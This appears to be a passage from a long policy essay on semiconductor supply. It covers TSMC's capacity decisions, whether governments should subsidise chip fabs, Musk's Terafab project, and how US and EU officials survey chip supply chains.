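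He doesn't think TSMC is being foolish, because a foundry's costs are mostly fixed and a large expansion that nobody needs would bring both losses and years of weak prices. But he argues that TSMC's caution in effect passes the risk to the cloud companies instead of removing it. If TSMC builds too little for 2028, they will lose sales that might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. They have hardly noticed this risk, because revenue that a company never earned doesn't appear in its accounts.

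The $20 billion example supports part of this. A foundry that declines to build when the chance of high demand is 40% avoids a 60% chance of losing $14 billion. It doesn't count what its customers lose if demand turns out high. The sums at stake for the foundry and its customers may also differ greatly. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time before* puts hyperscalers' expected spending in 2026 at $725 billion, more than eleven times TSMC's budget.

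There is still a good case that TSMC was right to be careful. In early 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT came out, its 3 nm lines were well short of full. A foundry that had spent heavily on 3 nm in 2023 would have opened the new lines in 2025 or 2026 and, in hindsight, would have filled them. But its managers would have had to approve the spending with little sign that they needed more capacity.

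Extra capacity costs TSMC money in a slump and may still not be ready when demand recovers. In its 2024 annual report, TSMC warns investors that it may have to shut down some lines when demand is weak and may be unable to restart them in time if demand then recovers quickly.

Demand for AI chips could also fall for reasons that no foundry controls. Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, says in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) that chipmakers would quickly be affected if the biggest buyers cut back their spending because borrowing became harder or AI labs slowed the development of new models. The second reason was plausible in October 2026, when fears about the dangers of AI had led to calls for such a slowdown in development.

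The claim that TSMC "offloaded" the risk also seems a little unfair. The cloud companies want someone to hold spare capacity in case AI grows as fast as they hope, but most have not paid TSMC to do so. Thompson himself says that begging TSMC to build more amounts to asking it to take the risk back for nothing. The cloud companies may well be better placed to carry the risk, since he expects them to lose revenue but not to go bankrupt. They could take on more of it by paying for capacity in advance.

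Thompson instead thinks TSMC's customers should help make Samsung or Intel a real alternative, because TSMC will take more risk only if it fears losing business. As in the option example, a rival makes waiting expensive. He admits that customers have good reasons to stay with TSMC, since switching takes years and may leave them with a worse chip.

Some customers have since begun to look for other suppliers. Tom's Hardware relays reports that Apple and Nvidia are considering Intel for some of their 2028 chips and that Apple has reached a preliminary agreement. Elon Musk wants his chip venture, Terafab, to start volume production in the second half of 2028, though he concedes the date is very uncertain. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that TSMC has held early talks about using Terafab's capacity. Wei said in October that he did not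 intend to "leave food on the table for others", according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026), a Taiwanese news summary of the call.

All of this fits Thompson's theory. When he wrote, TSMC planned to raise its spending by about 32% in 2026, and it later raised that figure to about 52%. But demand grew over the same months, and Wei says demand was the main reason, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to rivals. If TSMC and Intel both build for the same customers, one of them may also end up with an empty plant, a risk Thompson accepts more readily than a government might. He says his remedy is also the way to get an AI bubble, which he thinks would have benefits.

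### Caution or market power

TSMC may have a reason to build slowly besides its stated nervousness. It makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and scarcity can be profitable for a firm with that large a share.

Without the option to wait, the foundry that sees a 60% chance of high demand expects to gain $1.6 billion from the new plant. If it also owns several older plants, the extra output could lower chip prices and reduce their profits. If that loss is $3 billion when demand is high, the expected loss is 60% of $3 billion, or $1.8 billion. Building the new plant would then leave the company an expected $0.2 billion worse off, so it would not build, although a newcomer with the same costs and forecast but no older plants would.

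From outside, a dominant chipmaker looks the same as a cautious one. Both talk about discipline and careful planning, and both leave customers with fewer chips than they ask for. The difference matters for policy because a government that takes on some of the demand risk removes a cautious firm's reason for limiting capacity, but not a dominant firm's.

If TSMC were restricting output to profit from scarcity, it should be charging as much as its customers will pay, but it says it charges less. Its finance chief describes its pricing as "strategic, not opportunistic". Wei would like to charge more, but in July he ruled out sudden fourfold or fivefold increases because his customers could not survive them. The finance chief also said on a call in January that higher prices in recent years had only covered the rising cost of tools, materials and labour. An analyst on that call estimated that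 TSMC's average wafer price had risen about 20% in each of the last two years, but the average also rises when customers move to newer, more expensive processes.

TSMC rations its wafers, though it could use its power more fully by letting customers bid against each other. 聯合新聞網's *科技CEO三天王向台積要產能 凸顯AI訂單需求強勁* reports that at the groundbreaking for TSMC's fifth Arizona fab, Broadcom head Hock Tan recalled asking Wei for more capacity because they were good friends. Wei answered that Apple, AMD and Nvidia were good friends too, and asked what he was supposed to tell them.

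This is real evidence in TSMC's favour, but Wei makes these remarks where his customers can hear them. Moderate prices may also serve a dominant firm's interests in the long run, because a customer who feels overcharged has a much stronger reason to spend three years moving to Intel. And TSMC may be becoming more open about its bargaining power. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who took the October earnings call as an increasingly explicit assertion of that power.

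TSMC's recent profits don't show how much market power it has. Its gross margin rose from about 56% in 2024 to 59.9% in 2025 and 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, which is about ten points above its long-term target of at least 56% "through the cycle". Scarcity must explain part of this, but a cautious firm without any market power would also earn a lot in a boom. The foundry in the example expects to make nothing beyond its ordinary return if it builds at the break-even point of 54%. Yet if demand turns out high, its accounts will show a $12 billion gain on a $20 billion plant, and anyone who inspects them may well suspect a monopoly. Only an average over good and bad years could show whether TSMC's profits come from market power, and the AI boom has not yet had a bad year.

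Caution seems to explain TSMC's restraint in 2023 and 2024 better than a wish to profit from scarcity. When it held back the spending that would have eased today's shortage, it was earning roughly its target margin, and it still had room on its 3 nm lines in early 2025, so there was little scarcity to profit from. The evidence for caution is even clearer for the memory makers, which were losing money when they cut back. TSMC's motive in 2026 is harder to determine. It has more orders than it can fill and very high margins, and its spending is growing about as fast as its sales. Either a cautious firm or one comfortable with a shortage might spend that way.

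The two motives also reinforce each other. Each bust in the memory chip market made the surviving companies more afraid of overbuilding. It also removed competitors, which made it easier for the survivors to profit from keeping supply short.

A more direct test would be to remove the risk and see whether the firm builds. Suppose customers promised the foundry in the example that they would cover any loss on the new plant. At a 60% chance of high demand, it would then expect to gain $7.2 billion by building at once and $6.5 billion by waiting, so fear of low demand would no longer be a reason to delay. If it still refused, or wanted much more than its costs, and wasn't short of engineers or tools, that would suggest it was protecting the prices of chips from its older plants. Accepting would be weaker evidence that it wasn't, because a dominant firm might also take the offer if the new plant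 earned more than the old ones lost.

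## When private caution is a reason for public action

Either customers or a government could promise to cover a foundry's losses. A government would be risking taxpayers' money on a plant that the people closest to the market had turned down, so it needs an argument for stepping in. The usual argument has four premises: firms build less capacity than buyers want, extra capacity would also benefit people who don't pay for it, private contracts can't close the gap, and a government can close it for less than the benefit is worth.

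### Whether firms really build too little

The main evidence for a gap in 2026 is the queue for wafers and memory, but double orders, hopeful forecasts and TSMC's restrained prices all lengthen that queue. And a foundry that needs about a 54% chance of high demand to break even, but sees a 40% chance, is right to stay out.

Advance payments are better evidence of demand than forecasts, which customers can more easily exaggerate. Patel (2022), in *TSMC Throws Down a $40B-$44B Gauntlet, Far Surpassing Intel And Samsung*, reports that customers paid TSMC $6.7 billion in advance over six months for capacity beyond what it had planned. In the current shortage, customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines. So at least some buyers want more capacity than chipmakers intend to build and will commit money to get it. The case for public action can hold even if the foundry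 made no mistake, as long as a plant would be worth building once everyone's gains are counted.

### A plant that is worth having but that nobody builds

Suppose the $20 billion plant also brings $10 billion of benefits to people other than its owner, but only if demand is high. The plant is then worth $42 billion to society if demand is high and still $6 billion if demand is low. At a 40% chance of high demand, its average value is 0.4 × 42 + 0.6 × 6, or $20.4 billion. This is more than the plant costs, so society should build it, but the foundry declines because it can collect only $16.4 billion of that value.

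Society breaks even on a new plant at a 39% chance of high demand, but the foundry requires 54%. Between those figures, the foundry turns down plants that would benefit society. At 40%, however, the gain to society is only $0.4 billion, or 2% of the construction cost, and a small change could turn it into a loss.

| Change to the example | Value to society | Gain or loss after construction |
|---|---|---|
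| None | $20.4 billion | +$0.4 billion |
| The chance of high demand is 38% | $19.7 billion | −$0.3 billion |
| Others gain $8 billion, not $10 billion | $19.6 billion | −$0.4 billion |
| The plant costs $21 billion | $20.4 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Others also gain $2 billion if demand is low | $21.6 billion | +$1.6 billion |

Nobody can forecast demand for AI chips to within two percentage points. At a 40% chance of strong demand, the plant is worth its cost only if the benefit to others is at least $9 billion, so more than $1 billion of harm from the extra AI computing power would also make the plant not worth building.

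Society can also wait before building. If a year would settle whether demand is high, waiting offers a 40% chance of gaining $22 billion, which is worth about $8 billion today. Building immediately is better only if the delay would destroy about half of the plant's value. This calculation overstates the case for waiting, as it did for the foundry, but anyone seeking public money to build a fab now still has to explain what a delay would cost.

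The make-up of the $10 billion also determines who might pay for it. The sum could include knowledge that other chipmakers pick up, safer supply, and gains to chip users.

### Learning that spreads to other firms

A chipmaker's cost per chip falls as it makes more of a chip, largely because its yield rises. If engineers, toolmakers or customers carry some of what it learns to other chipmakers, a new plant lowers their costs too.

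Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured how much DRAM makers learn from each other's production. They had quarterly shipments from 32 firms between 1974 and 1992, covering seven generations of memory chips, along with average selling prices. They had no cost data, so they inferred each firm's costs from the price and its market share, assuming that firms compete by choosing how much to produce. They then related each firm's cost to its experience, defined as its own past output plus some fraction of every other firm's. The fraction would be zero if firms learned only from their own production and one if they learned equally from everyone's.

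Costs fell by an average of about 20% each time experience doubled. On average, a firm learned 28% as much from a chip made by another firm in the same country as from one of its own, and 32% as much from a foreign firm's chip, so the rival's location made little difference. If both figures are 30%, a firm that has made 1 million chips while its rivals have made 4 million has experience equivalent to making 2.2 million chips itself. Making another million would cut its costs by about 11%, while another million from a rival would cut them by about 4%.

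Irwin and Klenow warn that no direct policy conclusion follows. Some of this apparently free knowledge may have come through joint ventures or the hiring of engineers, so the firm that produced it may already have received something in return. Knowledge also spreads as easily between countries as within them, so a country that subsidises its own chipmakers is partly paying to lower costs abroad. If a fifth of the $10 billion went to foreigners, a government that counted only the benefits to its own citizens would reject the plant.

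In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, a 2026 revision of a 2024 working paper, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues study foundries but not memory. They use 17,089 quarterly survey responses from chip designers between 2004 and 2019, which give each order's price, number of wafers and country of manufacture. Assuming that a foundry learns only from its past output of the same technology, they estimate that costs fall by 4.5% with each doubling of experience. The estimate rises to 12.4% when they let learning carry over between a foundry's own technologies, and to 22.3% when they also let it cross borders. A foundry learns about seven times as much from one of its own wafers as from a foreign one, but there are so many foreign wafers that it probably learns more from them in total.

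The jump to 22.3% depends on how one interprets latecomers' prices. China's foundries entered the 90 nm generation with prices well below those in Taiwan and Japan, then lowered them only slowly. Goldberg and colleagues take the low starting price as a sign that the newcomers had learned from the leaders. State support during the first years of production would produce the same pattern, and they can't rule it out for China, although latecomers in other countries also entered at low prices.

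A foundry already takes its own learning into account, so it would be wrong to count that learning as a benefit to others. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that wafers from Taiwan would have cost about 9% more if its foundries had ignored the future savings from experience. In effect, the foundries accept lower profits early on to learn faster.

Both studies find spillovers large enough to matter, but neither shows how much knowledge would leak from a fab built in 2026. The later data stop three years before TSMC's 3 nm process went into production, and firms and governments can now keep frontier technology from whole countries. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* adds that learning comes from deliberate work on yields and that firms lose some of it when they transfer a new process. Public support for research on how to make chips costs much less than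 paying for fabs, and Irwin and Klenow (1996) write in *Sematech*, a study of a research consortium that the American government subsidised, that spillovers may justify such support.

### Security of supply and gains to chip users

The security argument is stronger, at least for building plants outside Taiwan. Bown and Wang (2024) treat the concentration of production in East Asia as a problem that goes beyond industrial-policy questions of market and technological leadership. If a blockade stopped Taiwan's exports, chip designers would lose profits on the undelivered chips, but carmakers, hospitals and armies would lose much more.

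Designers know about this risk and could already pay extra for wafers made elsewhere, but Ben Thompson explains in Stratechery that companies are reluctant to insure against a geopolitical event that may never happen. A designer that did so would also have higher costs than its rivals in every year without a crisis, and many of the people it protected would not be its customers. Goldberg and colleagues point out that learning by doing makes the exposure worse because it favours whoever has produced the most, so production gathers in a few places even when every firm behaves efficiently.

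A plant that keeps running through a slump in AI demand still protects its country, so some of this security benefit belongs in the low-demand case. The last row of the table shows how much difference that makes.

Gains to chip users are easy to overcount. When a new plant pushes down the price of chips that people would have bought anyway, buyers gain what chipmakers lose. Society gains from the extra chips, which are worth more to their users than they cost to make. Society may also gain if each purchase makes a chip more useful to other buyers, for instance through shared technical standards. Using a theoretical model, Hashimzade and Sun (*Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets*, 2026) show that two governments competing with subsidies can leave both countries better off if this effect is strong and the two countries' products are not close substitutes. Otherwise the subsidies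 mostly take business from the other country.

Foundries may be closer to the bad case. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that a small supplier that raised its price by 1% would have sold roughly 16% fewer wafers of a given technology. But their estimate covers 2004 to 2019, and moving a leading-edge design to another foundry now takes years. Goldberg and colleagues are still simulating what happens when two countries subsidise chipmaking at once.

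### Whether rich buyers can carry the risk

Chip users, unlike the general public, can sign a contract with the foundry. At a 40% chance of high demand, the foundry is $3.6 billion short on average. Its customers could pay that sum in advance or promise to pay $6 billion if demand turns out low, which has a 60% chance of happening. If they would receive at least $9 billion of the $10 billion benefit, either deal is worthwhile for them and the government doesn't need to act. If half of the benefit goes to other chipmakers and the public, the customers expect only $2 billion from the plant and won't pay $3.6 billion for it.

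The advance payments of 2021 were deals of roughly this kind. Patel puts Nvidia's part at more than $3 billion, some of which went to packaging and testing firms. In one quarter Nvidia paid suppliers $1.64 billion in advance and agreed to pay another $1.79 billion later. Its outstanding purchase and supply obligations rose to $6.9 billion, from $2.57 billion a year earlier. TSMC set a capital budget of $40–44 billion for 2022, when observers had expected $30–35 billion, and Patel estimates that the advances nearly covered the difference. But TSMC's later totals imply that it spent only about $36 billion that year, less than it had budgeted despite the advances.

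Buyers in 2026 are sharing risk in other parts of the supply chain, for example through Intel's substrate agreements and customer funding for Samsung Electro-Mechanics' new lines. Those plants cost a fraction of what a leading-edge fab does. A promise to pay later also becomes less reliable as the sum grows, because it falls due when demand is low and customers are financially weakest. Amazon could keep such a promise, but an AI company that depends on investors' money might not.

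Customers could instead place orders with Intel or Samsung, as Thompson urges. But switching takes years, and he points out that it saves little, because the chip is a small part of a whole system's cost, while a failure could ruin a product. Intel says it needs a large outside customer to earn an acceptable return. The first such customer would spend years helping Intel's engineers improve the process, and its competitors could then use the improved process or cite it when bargaining with TSMC, so every customer would rather go second. Apple's reported agreement with Intel is still preliminary.

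### Musk's own fab

Elon Musk has chosen to build Terafab, a joint Tesla and SpaceX project meant to make, package and test logic and memory chips on one site. *Elon Musk outlines Tesla-SpaceX "Terafab" to build advanced chips in Austin* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that Musk told Tesla's investors in January 2026 that the company's suppliers would fall far short of its needs. He has spoken of starting at about 100,000 wafers a month and eventually reaching a million.

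Work on the first phase began in October 2026 in Grimes County, Texas. This phase will cost $16.8 billion, less than the usual price of one large leading-edge fab. NTN24's *¿Qué es Terafab?* puts the total at $55–119 billion over as many as four phases. Texas has promised SpaceX a $30 million grant, according to Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026). The grant is less than 0.2% of the first phase's cost, though the project may also qualify for the federal tax credit.

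A research site in Austin should produce the first working test chip in May or June 2027, according to *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab обретает формы* (2026). Musk's uncertain target for volume production is the third quarter of 2028, according to Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026). None of his companies has run a foundry. Intel remains a partner. Musk says TSMC will not operate Terafab, but he hasn't ruled out leasing part of it to TSMC.

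Machines may be a bigger obstacle than money. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, told Business Insider that a new customer probably waits a couple of years for a machine from ASML. *Terafab da 119 miliardi di dollari, la mega-fabbrica di chip*, an unconfirmed account in the small Italian outlet L'Identità, says the first EUV machine will arrive by mid-2027 and talks are under way on as many as 100 by 2030. ASML already expects to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, so every machine Terafab gets in those years leaves one fewer for other chipmakers.

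Terafab shows that at least one group of buyers will take on all the demand risk itself. But few others could afford to, and Musk wants the chips for his own robots, cars and satellites. A carmaker that ran short in a Taiwan crisis could not count on getting any of them.

### What officials know and what they can value

Even where private contracts fail, a government may do worse. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, doubts that American officials can predict technology, understand supply chains or pick winning firms as well as private investors can. Miller (2022) gives an example in *Rewire*. In 1959, the US military commissioned a study of the future of miniature circuits. The researchers visited 15 firms and laboratories, including Texas Instruments and Fairchild, which were then making the first integrated circuits. They reported no sign that either company was about to start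 a new industry.

Officials also get much of their information from companies that want money. A foundry that privately sees a 60% chance of high demand has an incentive to tell the government 40% and collect $3.6 billion. Trade bodies also have an interest in making large claims. In 1983 the American chip industry's association said DRAM was the product that let firms cut costs on nearly all their other chips. If true, that would have been a good reason to support it. But when Irwin and Klenow tested whether experience with one generation of DRAM helped with the next, they found weak effects in only two of seven generations.

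Raising the $3.6 billion through taxes also has a cost. If each tax dollar discourages more than about 11 cents' worth of other activity, that cost uses up the whole $0.4 billion gain. The Bush Center's *The Do’s and Don’ts of industrial policy* concludes from the American record in semiconductors that intervention can help a sector grow, but at a much higher cost than most people realise.

The best reply is that a government doesn't need a better forecast than the foundry's to reach a different decision. In the example, both put the chance of high demand at 40%, but the government counts $10 billion that the foundry can't collect. If officials claimed to know that the chance was really 60%, Miller's objection would apply in full. Miller himself gives government a clear role in dealing with the concentration of chipmaking in and around China, because it is a security question.

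Officials can also make up for some of their ignorance by saying what they need and letting firms compete to supply it. The MIT engineer in charge of the Apollo spacecraft's guidance system ordered chips from several companies and tested them. He chose Fairchild, then little known, because its chips arrived on time and cost much less than those of its bigger rivals. A government that pays for a fab has a harder job because it must commit most of the money before it can test any wafers.

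The reply has some historical support. Goldberg and colleagues know of no latecomer that built a successful chip industry without aggressive state help at the start, though the successful latecomers all needed foreign technology too. But this evidence covers only successes, so it doesn't show how often the same help failed.

Security has no market price, so estimates of the plant's benefits are hard to disprove. With the threshold at $9 billion, officials who like the plant can value its benefits at $11 billion, while those who dislike it can say $8 billion. Public money also can't buy machines that ASML has not made. Until toolmakers catch up, a subsidised fab may get equipment that would otherwise have gone to another fab.

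## How governments survey the supply chain

Companies hold most of the data that would show a government which step in the supply chain has a shortage, and they keep it private. Officials can listen to the firms that lobby them or survey firms all along the chain. The US Commerce Department has run at least three large surveys since 2021, and the European Union is rewriting its rules for them.

### From one product to its distant suppliers

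Officials start with one product, because "chips" covers thousands of products made in very different fabs. If they choose the accelerator, they list its inputs, then the inputs to each of those. For example, packaging requires substrates, which are made with insulating film and glass cloth, and the cloth is made from a special glass. Officials can stop following a branch when they reach an input that many firms sell or that buyers could quickly replace.

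Officials then ask firms at every level of the supply chain how much they can make in a month, how much of that capacity they use, what they hold in stock, who has ordered from them and what expansion they have planned. Capacity and utilisation show whether a step in the chain could produce more now. Stocks show how long firms downstream could keep producing if that step stopped. Orders and expansion plans help officials judge whether a shortage will end by itself before a publicly funded plant could open.

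Next, officials check the answers against outside sources, such as commercial databases of the world's fabs. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the American trade body, uses one of these databases to estimate that capacity for mature chips, those made on older processes, grew from 6 million wafers a month in 2015 to 8.5 million in 2023. If chipmakers' own answers for 2023 added up to 10 million, some of them had probably exaggerated or counted a line twice. Officials can also compare chipmakers' plans with toolmakers' figures. ASML expects to be able to make about 85 EUV machines in 2027, so if chipmakers' plans for that year need 120, some of those plans will slip. Customs records are less useful, because a chip that arrives from a packaging plant in Malaysia may contain a die from Taiwan.

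Finally, officials test what happens if a supplier fails. In the second section's invented example, memory limits output to 250,000 accelerators a month. Suppose one memory maker supplies 20% of the stacks, one packaging firm has 10% of the slots, and one company makes 95% of the film that every package needs. Suppose also that film supply just matches packaging capacity.

| Supplier that stops | What remains each month | Accelerators a month | Time that stocks cover |
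|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 250,000 | |
| Memory maker | 1,600,000 stacks | 200,000 | 1 week |
| Packaging firm | 252,000 slots | 250,000 | none needed |
| Film maker | film for 14,000 packages | 14,000 | 8 weeks |

A six-week closure at the memory maker would cut output by a fifth at five companies, while a closure of the same length at the film maker would not reduce anyone's output. Officials who considered only these immediate losses would put all their money into memory, even though losing the film maker for a year would be far worse than losing the memory maker.

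### The request of September 2021

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, published a questionnaire for the whole industry during the chip shortage that stopped car plants. The bureau's *Notice of Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply* (2021) gave firms 45 days to answer.

The bureau asked chipmakers for each product's sales, order backlog and three largest customers. It asked how long delivery took at each phase of production, both in 2019 and at the time of the survey, and how many days of stock the firm held. It also asked how firms allocated scarce output, whether they had unused capacity and why, and which single change would most increase supply within six months. It asked chip users which chips were hardest to get, how much of their own production they had postponed, and whether suppliers had broken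 delivery commitments.

The bureau asked users how many chips they would buy over the next six months if there were no shortage, and how many they expected to get. The gap between the two is a better measure of unmet demand than an order book, since a buyer can place the same order twice. But in the listed questions, the bureau didn't ask chipmakers for their total capacity in wafers a month or ask any firm to name its suppliers' suppliers. It could therefore use the replies to identify which users were short of chips, but not to trace the shortage very far up the supply chain.

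*Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*, published by the U.S. Department of Commerce in January 2022, summarises replies from more than 150 organisations, including nearly every major chip producer. The main bottleneck was wafer capacity, though firms also named materials, packaging and testing. The worst shortages were in older chips made on 40 to 800 nm processes, such as the microcontrollers in cars and medical devices. The findings were therefore of little direct use for planning a leading-edge fab.

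The survey found that users' median stocks had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in September 2021, four months before the results were published. The department pointed out that if a foreign chip plant closed for two or three weeks, an American factory with only three to five days of stock could shut. The median covers only the chips that users found hardest to get and, according to Knight's *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels*, comes from just 25 users.

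The demand figure has the same weakness, because it covers only the chips that buyers had singled out. They wanted up to 17% more of these in 2021 than in 2019. A shorter U.S. Department of Commerce announcement put the increase at "as much as 20%" and listed among its findings that most fabs were running above 90% of capacity. The fuller results take a similar utilisation figure from the Semiconductor Industry Association, many of whose members stood to receive subsidies. Fab capacity may well have been the main problem, but the department collected the evidence while it was pressing Congress for $52 billion for domestic chipmaking, and it used the results to make that case.

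### Surveys that firms must answer

Replying in 2021 was voluntary, but the department said it would use the "tools at our disposal" to pursue firms that had not replied or had left gaps. One such tool was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president wide powers over industry for national defence. Section 705 of the Act lets the government demand information, by subpoena if necessary. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is too small to matter to a large chipmaker, so any deterrent must come from the threat of prosecution.

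The power under Section 705 lapses unless Congress renews it. Section 705 is not among the few permanent sections of the Act listed in Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Congress did not extend the Act until November 2025, after its expiry date of 30 September, and a firm that received a questionnaire in between might have felt free to ignore it. The Act was due to expire again on 30 September 2026. That April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend it to 2031, according to Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

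CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* shows that the administration was still invoking the Act in late October. A September stopgap law probably kept it in force. Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* reports that this law extended various expiring powers to 11 December, but doesn't name the Defense Production Act among them. In November the bureau and the Pentagon announced another survey, on 3D printing, covering about 500 manufacturers, according to Newsroom America.

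The Bureau of Industry and Security used the Act in January 2024 to survey mature chips and dependence on China. The Japan Times (2023) had reported a plan to question more than 100 companies. According to the bureau, the Secretary of Commerce requested the survey after an assessment that Congress had ordered. About 200 organisations, which together made over 60% of the world's chip sales, took part in that assessment.

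The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors* draws on replies from 97 companies that put chips in their products and 22 that supply chips. The bureau doesn't say how many firms it asked, so outsiders can't calculate the response rate. Together, the 97 chip users had nearly $3 trillion in annual revenue and used about $111 billion worth of chips, more than a sixth of world sales in 2023.

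Even so, 44% of them could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese-owned foundries. Another 38% knew that some did, and 17% could say that none did. When products used in American defence supply chains contained, or probably contained, such chips, respondents could identify the foundry in only 23% of cases. A subpoena can make reluctant firms answer, but it doesn't help when they lack the information.

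The bureau still estimated that chips from Chinese-owned foundries made up about 2.8% of the chips in respondents' products, and that products accounting for 66% of sales contained or probably contained at least one. The second figure is much higher because a product can contain hundreds of chips, and the average car in the survey had over 1,700. If each chip had an independent 2.8% chance of coming from such a foundry, a product with 100 chips would have a 94% chance of containing at least one.

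These percentages depend heavily on a few firms. Three large respondents accounted for 80% of the estimated use of Chinese-made chips, so an error by one of them could noticeably shift the total. The press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Publishes Assessment on the Use of Mature-Node Chips* (2024), also stated the findings a little more strongly than the report did. It changed 44% to "about half" and described products that "contained or likely contained" Chinese-made chips as containing them.

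### Europe's alerts and its proposed platform

The EU's Chips Act of 2023 relies more on cooperation. The Commission and national governments map the industry and watch for early signs of trouble, coordinating through a European Semiconductor Board that has a seat for every member state. Firms normally provide information voluntarily. The Commission can require them to report their capacity and any disruptions only if the Council, which represents the member states, declares a crisis.

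The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as Chips Act 2.0, would replace that law. In the introductory memorandum, dated 3 June, the Commission concedes that the EU still lacks the means to anticipate and assess disruptions in time. It wants companies to set up a shared data platform with its support. Firms would pool aggregated information that is not commercially sensitive to build a digital model of the supply chain. After an alert, the Commission could question individual firms and the platform, but only to get information it needed. Firms on the platform would not have to answer the questions sent to individual firms.

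The exemption gives firms a good reason to join, but it could leave the Commission short of information when it most needs it. Suppose ten substrate makers together report three months of stock. Nine of them might still have almost nothing while the tenth has a full warehouse, or all ten might buy their film from the same plant. After an alert, the Commission would want to know which firms were about to run out, but if all ten had joined, none would have to say, and the platform could pass on only what they had given it. Parliament and the Council, which must both approve the bill, could limit the exemption to information that the platform can provide.

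The Commission would also struggle to learn much about advanced chips from European firms. European companies earn less than 10% of the industry's revenue, and the EU gets nearly all its chips below 5 nm from the United States and Asia. ASML and Zeiss could tell the Commission a lot about EUV machines, but the HBM makers and TSMC are headquartered elsewhere. The Commission might therefore see a toolmaking bottleneck early but learn about a memory bottleneck from European customers who had already run short.

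The Commission has also promised a crisis plan by the second quarter of 2027 that will set out who does what before and during a shortage. It will draw on a simulated supply disruption that the Commission ran with member states in 2025, the first such exercise. The Commission is writing the plan alongside the bill, so the plan could be ready before the powers it relies on.

### Why the answers mislead

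Firms guard their capacity and customer lists because rivals could use them. In 2021 the bureau let firms mark answers as confidential if they also filed a public version, and it published only combined figures. This encourages frank answers, but outsiders can't check the conclusions. Combining figures also protects firms poorly when there are few of them. If officials published total HBM capacity, each of the three makers could subtract its own figure to work out the other two's combined capacity. Makers who can see each other's expansion plans may find it easier to keep supply short, so competition authorities need to supervise a company-run platform closely.

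Double orders inflate reported demand, and officials can find some of them by matching buyers' answers with sellers'. Suppose accelerator designers report that they need 2.6 million memory stacks a month, but memory makers report orders from them for 3.4 million. The extra 0.8 million must be duplicates or purchases for stock. But officials can match the orders only if both sides name their customers and suppliers for each product, which is some of the most sensitive information they have. The bureau asked for only the top three customers. Even perfect matching would not reveal honest overconfidence about demand, which worries C.C. Wei of TSMC.

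Most firms know little about their supply chains beyond their direct suppliers. One company told the bureau that it buys many parts through distributors and that suppliers sometimes refuse to share component details they consider proprietary. Taking a product apart often doesn't help either, since a chip may carry no visible sign of who made it. Officials can instead ask suppliers further up the chain who their customers are, such as asking a glass-cloth maker who buys its cloth. But the cloth maker may be in Japan, where an American subpoena has little force, so officials would need its voluntary cooperation or help from the Japanese government. The United States and the EU have agreed to share non-confidential information on mature chips.

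A government can also make firms trace their chips themselves. From December 2027, American agencies may not buy products that contain chips from certain Chinese firms, so suppliers will have to find out whose chips their products contain. Suppliers will bear the cost of tracing first and will presumably pass some of it on to taxpayers.

Firms that hope for public money have reason to slant their answers. Foundries' customers may also overstate their needs because they would like more capacity at someone else's expense. In the 2024 survey, one chip supplier said it remained to be seen how far customers would commit to the capacity they said they needed. Officials get better evidence from records that firms made for other purposes, such as tool orders, deposits and board-approved budgets. But someone has to audit these records, and firms that would have filled in a short form without much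 thought may consult their lawyers before handing them over.

Firms that hope for protection from imports have a similar motive. Several suppliers complained of very low Chinese prices. Where they could compare the prices they paid for wafers, the median price at Chinese-owned foundries was 10% lower. The complaint was about rival chips, not wafers, so this figure doesn't refute it, but it gives officials one firm number to compare with the complaint.

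The answers also go out of date. Eleven months passed between the start of the mature-chip survey and its report. TSMC's packaging shortage eased and then worsened again within a few months of 2026, so officials relying on a survey that slow could have thought the shortage was nearly over when it was getting worse. They could send a few important firms a much shorter questionnaire every quarter, but they would learn less from each reply and the firms would have to keep answering indefinitely. A system that covers only one kind of event is easier to keep current. During the pandemic, for example, the American government ran an early-alert system that tracked only chip plant closures caused by COVID-19.

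### Software that reads company reports

Software could reduce the work of surveying companies by reading what they already publish. Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) tried this in *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains*, using a system they built at the German chipmaker Infineon and the Technical University of Munich. They want it to supply information for a chart that a European industry alliance uses to rank risks and opportunities.

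For each of five companies (Intel, Infineon, Texas Instruments, Air Liquide and Siltronic), the software ran 44 web searches for annual reports, regulatory filings and similar documents from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked out every risk or opportunity in the text and sorted it into one of 180 categories. The software merged items that meant the same thing, then scored the resulting list. An item scored higher if its category mattered more to the whole industry, if its source was recent and if it was linked to major past events. The search yielded 76,207 items across the five companies. A person would need nearly 1,300 hours to read them all at a minute each.

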